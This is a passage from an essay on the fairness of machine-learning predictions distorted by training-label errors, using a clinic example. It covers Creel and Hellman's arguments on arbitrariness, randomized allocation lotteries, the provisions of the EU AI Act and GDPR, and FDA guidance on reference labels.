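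The same model also makes an error about a man who falls ill. Staff at the clinic rarely record the disease in patients whose symptoms are as mild as his, so almost any set of recording errors would have led to the same prediction. His error is therefore systematic, unlike hers, which was due to chance. Both patients are ill and untreated, so any moral difference between the errors must come from something other than the physical harm.

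### A decision without a reason

The clinic can truthfully tell the woman that she did not get the drug because the most accurate model available put her below the cut-off. But it put her below rather than above because clerks made mistakes in certain strangers' files, not because of anything about her.

Some researchers think this arbitrariness makes such decisions illegitimate. As Lee and colleagues summarize the objection for predictive multiplicity, a decision is hard to justify on its merits if it depends on which of several equally defensible models someone picked. Meyer and colleagues argue that the choice of dataset deserves the same scrutiny as the choice of model.

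This objection applies to far more than label errors. Even if every label is correct, borderline predictions depend on which patients happened to be in the training data. A doctor's judgment similarly depends on which patients the doctor happens to have seen. If a missing reason of this kind made a decision wrong, most borderline decisions based on experience would be wrong too.

*The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022), which is mainly about hiring and lending, argues that arbitrariness alone wrongs nobody. A model is a rule and gives the same answer whenever it gets the same inputs, so its decisions aren't arbitrary in the sense of ignoring rules. A more plausible complaint is that a decision was unreasonable, but that depends on whose interests it should have served. If a lender has a duty to applicants or to the public, a bad refusal is wrong because it breaks that duty,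 and calling it arbitrary adds nothing. If the lender is only pursuing profit, refusing a good borrower is a business mistake, but borrowers have no right to a lender who pursues profit efficiently.

One mistake does not make a tool unreasonable either, since every tool makes some. An applicant would have to show that the evidence favored a better tool. Creel and Hellman also consider the principle of treating like cases alike. They reply that people are alike only with respect to some purpose, so a tool that treats two equally skilled workers differently is just a less effective way to find skilled workers.

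They make exceptions where people have other rights, as in criminal justice. The clinic seems to be another exception, because it owes the woman care. By their reasoning, whether it wronged her depends on how well it met that duty with the evidence it had. If it used the best available model and had no sign that the prediction was doubtful, it made an honest mistake, like a doctor who relies on a good test that happens to be wrong. But if the clinic could easily have retrained the model on plausible corrected labels, and half of the retrained models would have predicted the disease, then it treated a near toss-up as settled. That would have been careless even if she had stayed healthy.

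### The same error at every institution

For Creel and Hellman, the moral problem begins when many institutions repeat the same exclusion. Over a third of the 100 largest American companies used the same firm, HireVue, to screen job applicants, according to a 2021 source they cite. Rival products can also make the same mistakes if their developers train them on the same data, such as a widely used public dataset, because the models all learn from the same random label errors.

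Suppose ten clinics each have an even chance of refusing the woman. If each clinic trains a model on its own records, with their own errors, the chance that all ten refuse her is 1 in 1,024. If all ten buy the same model, the chance is 1 in 2. On average, five clinics refuse her in either case, but with the shared model she cannot get a useful second opinion.

A person who is shut out of most jobs or loans loses far more than someone who misses one. Creel and Hellman argue that exclusion on this scale needs a justification. An arbitrary rule cannot provide one, and even a rule that serves each company's interests may not. They therefore want to prevent the same people from being rejected repeatedly across companies, whether or not the rule is arbitrary.

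One proposal is to pick at random, for each decision, from a set of about equally accurate models. Suppose 10 of 1,000 job applicants are qualified. One model accepts all the qualified applicants except Juan, and another accepts all of them except Alice. Each model is right about 999 people, so an employer has no reason to prefer either. If every employer uses the first model, Juan never gets an interview. If employers pick between the two at random, Juan and Alice will both get some interviews.

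Human decision-makers could also break the repetition by giving a score little weight, as the admissions officers in Lee and colleagues' experiment may have done. But *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) argues that human inconsistency is a poor substitute for planned randomness, because social bias often concentrates bad outcomes on people from marginalized groups.

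### The case for a deliberate lottery

Jain and colleagues go further than Creel and Hellman, arguing that even a single decision-maker should often use a lottery when there isn't enough of a good for everyone who deserves it. They build on the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, a reason why fairness requires giving someone a good. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to either of them outright ignores the other's claim. A lottery gives both a chance, which Broome considers the next best thing to the kidney.

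Broome extends this to unequal claims through a weighted lottery, which gives the stronger claim a better chance but still gives the weaker one some chance. Suppose one patient has a 51% chance of surviving with the kidney and the other has 49%. A lottery weighted by these figures gives the kidney to the first patient 51% of the time. The recipient's expected chance of survival is then 50%, only slightly lower than the 51% if the first patient always received the kidney.

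The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that the weaker claimant might win when the claims are very unequal. Jain and colleagues illustrate this with survival chances of 99% and 1%. The lottery again lowers the average chance of survival by about one percentage point, because the second patient wins only one time in a hundred. But when that happens, someone who would almost certainly have lived goes without the kidney, and the recipient will almost certainly die anyway. The average loss therefore doesn't explain why this lottery seems so much less fair than the other.

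Jain and colleagues propose a partial lottery, which gives some places outright to the people with the strongest claims and draws lots for the rest among people near the cut-off. They tested it on Swiss unemployment records from 2003, assuming that a quarter of people could get help finding work and that it should go to those who would otherwise be unemployed for at least a year. When all the places went to the people with the highest predicted risk, 63.3% of those chosen were in that group. Allocating half of the places by lottery lowered that share by only 0.8 percentage points.

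Another version bases the odds on disagreement between models. Jain and colleagues trained 11 models on random halves of the training data. People whom all the models ranked in the top quarter got a place, and everyone else's odds depended on how many models ranked them there. With random forests, the lottery decided about a third of the places, and the share of places that went to the right people fell from 64.3% to 64.1%. With single decision trees, it decided about three-quarters of the places, and the share fell from 62.9% to 61.5%. A hospital could do the same with models retrained on plausible corrected labels, so that the odds reflected doubt about its records.

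### How label errors differ from a fair lottery

The phrase "lottery of mistakes" might suggest that label errors at least treat everyone equally. They have little in common with the lotteries that Jain and colleagues defend:

| | Weighted lottery | Label errors |
|---|---|---|
| What sets the odds | The strength of each person's claim | How staff make mistakes, and how many similar patients are in the records |
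| Who chose the odds | Someone who can announce and defend them | Nobody |
| When the draw happens | At each allocation | Once, before training, and then reused for every patient |
| Who gains when someone loses | Another claimant | Often nobody |

The odds can be very unequal. Predictions tend to vary most for people with unusual features, although their claim to treatment is no weaker.

The woman cannot get a new draw by trying again, because the same draw applies to every patient. If she returns to the clinic next month with the same features, the model will make the same prediction, and it will do so for every patient with those features until the clinic retrains it.

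The last row of the table matters most in her case. A patient who loses a fair lottery for a kidney can at least know that someone else received it. If the clinic has enough of the drug for everyone who needs it, denying it to her helps nobody. Her need for the drug also does not depend on other patients' needs, so the argument from competing claims does not apply. Jain and colleagues reject lotteries in criminal justice on similar grounds, because a court must judge each defendant separately.

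Randomizing would also make the clinic less accurate. If 70 of 100 identical patients need the drug, as in the earlier group with a 70% risk, treating them all results in 30 errors. Treating each one with 70% probability would on average give the drug to 21 who don't need it and withhold it from 21 who do, making 42 errors. The clinic should use a lottery only if it runs short of the drug.

### Errors that fall on one group

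A predictable error may be worse for the person than an arbitrary one. Suppose a model is wrong about 50 of 1,000 patients. If the errors are spread evenly, everyone has a 5% chance of one. If all 50 fall within a group of 100 patients, half of that group gets a wrong prediction and nobody else does. The model is 95% accurate in both cases, but in the second it is useless to that group.

Concentrated errors can also compound. Jain and colleagues give the example of health systems that favor patients with a longer predicted life expectancy. That prediction partly reflects the care people received in the past, so a group that once had worse access to care will get less of it again. Creel and Hellman note that if discrimination law protects the group, the unequal effect needs a justification whether or not the rule is arbitrary.

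Their concern about repetition also applies more strongly to the man than to the woman. Ten clinics with separate records would rarely all refuse her, because the random errors in each clinic's records would differ. But if staff at all ten overlook mild cases, all ten clinics will refuse him, and choosing among their models at random would not help.

On the other hand, a predictable error is easier to prevent. Once the clinic knows that its model fails patients with mild symptoms, it can correct the model or send those patients to a doctor. Nobody can give the woman a warning that specific, although a measure such as disagreement could mark her prediction as doubtful. The clinic also has less excuse for leaving a predictable error in place.

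This suggests that an arbitrary error is not worse in itself. The worst case is a predictable error that someone could have found but nobody corrected, particularly if it affects a group that is already badly served. A chance error is more excusable, unless the clinic ignored evidence that the prediction was uncertain or many institutions share the same model. In practice, the two kinds overlap, because small groups often have both less stable predictions and less reliable records.

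### Rules about averages

The European Union's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, which include many used in medicine, hiring and lending. *Article 10*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act as amended in July 2026, requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors". An introductory passage of the Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, specifies that these requirements cover the labels.

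The words "to the best extent possible" are important because no large set of medical records is free of errors. The Commission's summary leaves them out, but it is not legally binding. The article also covers how developers label and clean data, and it requires them to state their assumptions about what the data measure. This requirement applies directly to proxies, such as rearrest used as a measure of reoffending.

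The European Commission's *Article 15* also requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the developer must declare in the instructions for use. Its *Article 13* requires those instructions to describe any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy and, "when appropriate", the system's performance for "specific persons or groups of persons". In practice, an accuracy rate will describe groups rather than specific persons, because it can only be calculated from many cases. Developers could also declare an accuracy that they measured against noisy labels, which would only show how often the system's outputs match the records.

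These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment adopted that July, postponed them, partly because the technical standards that developers need were late. Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026) reports that they will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices, the date is August 2028. The amendment also lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements for these products where the other laws protect people equally well.

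In its 2007 guidance on diagnostic tests, the US Food and Drug Administration asks companies to compare a new test with a reference standard, the best available method for establishing who has the condition. Companies that use a weaker comparison should report "agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the agency asks companies to explain how they established their reference labels and how uncertain those labels are. This information would help reviewers judge a device's average performance, but a patient still would not know how far to trust one prediction.

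### Rights for the individual

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, organizations must take every reasonable step to keep personal data accurate, and people can have mistakes in their own data corrected. This would help a patient whose own record was wrong, but the woman's record may be correct, because the errors that changed her prediction are in other patients' files. She has no right to inspect those files, and the patients who can may not know they contain errors.

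The regulation, as adopted in 2016, also gives people a right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that significantly affects them, with some exceptions. If the exception is based on a contract or the person's consent, they can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

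A human review could help the woman if a doctor examined her and found early signs of the disease. It would help less if the doctor only looked at the same features and score, since the doctor couldn't tell from them that different label errors would have reversed the prediction.

Other laws require explanations. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision that seriously affects them. This right applies only to uses listed in Annex III, so it would not cover a model regulated solely as a medical device. American lenders must give reasons when they refuse a loan. Creel and Hellman list three purposes for such explanations: exposing decisions based on race or sex, showing applicants what they could improve, and letting them correct false information, such as a bankruptcy that never happened. A lender can serve all three purposes without checking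 whether the model would have approved the applicant if its training labels had contained different errors.
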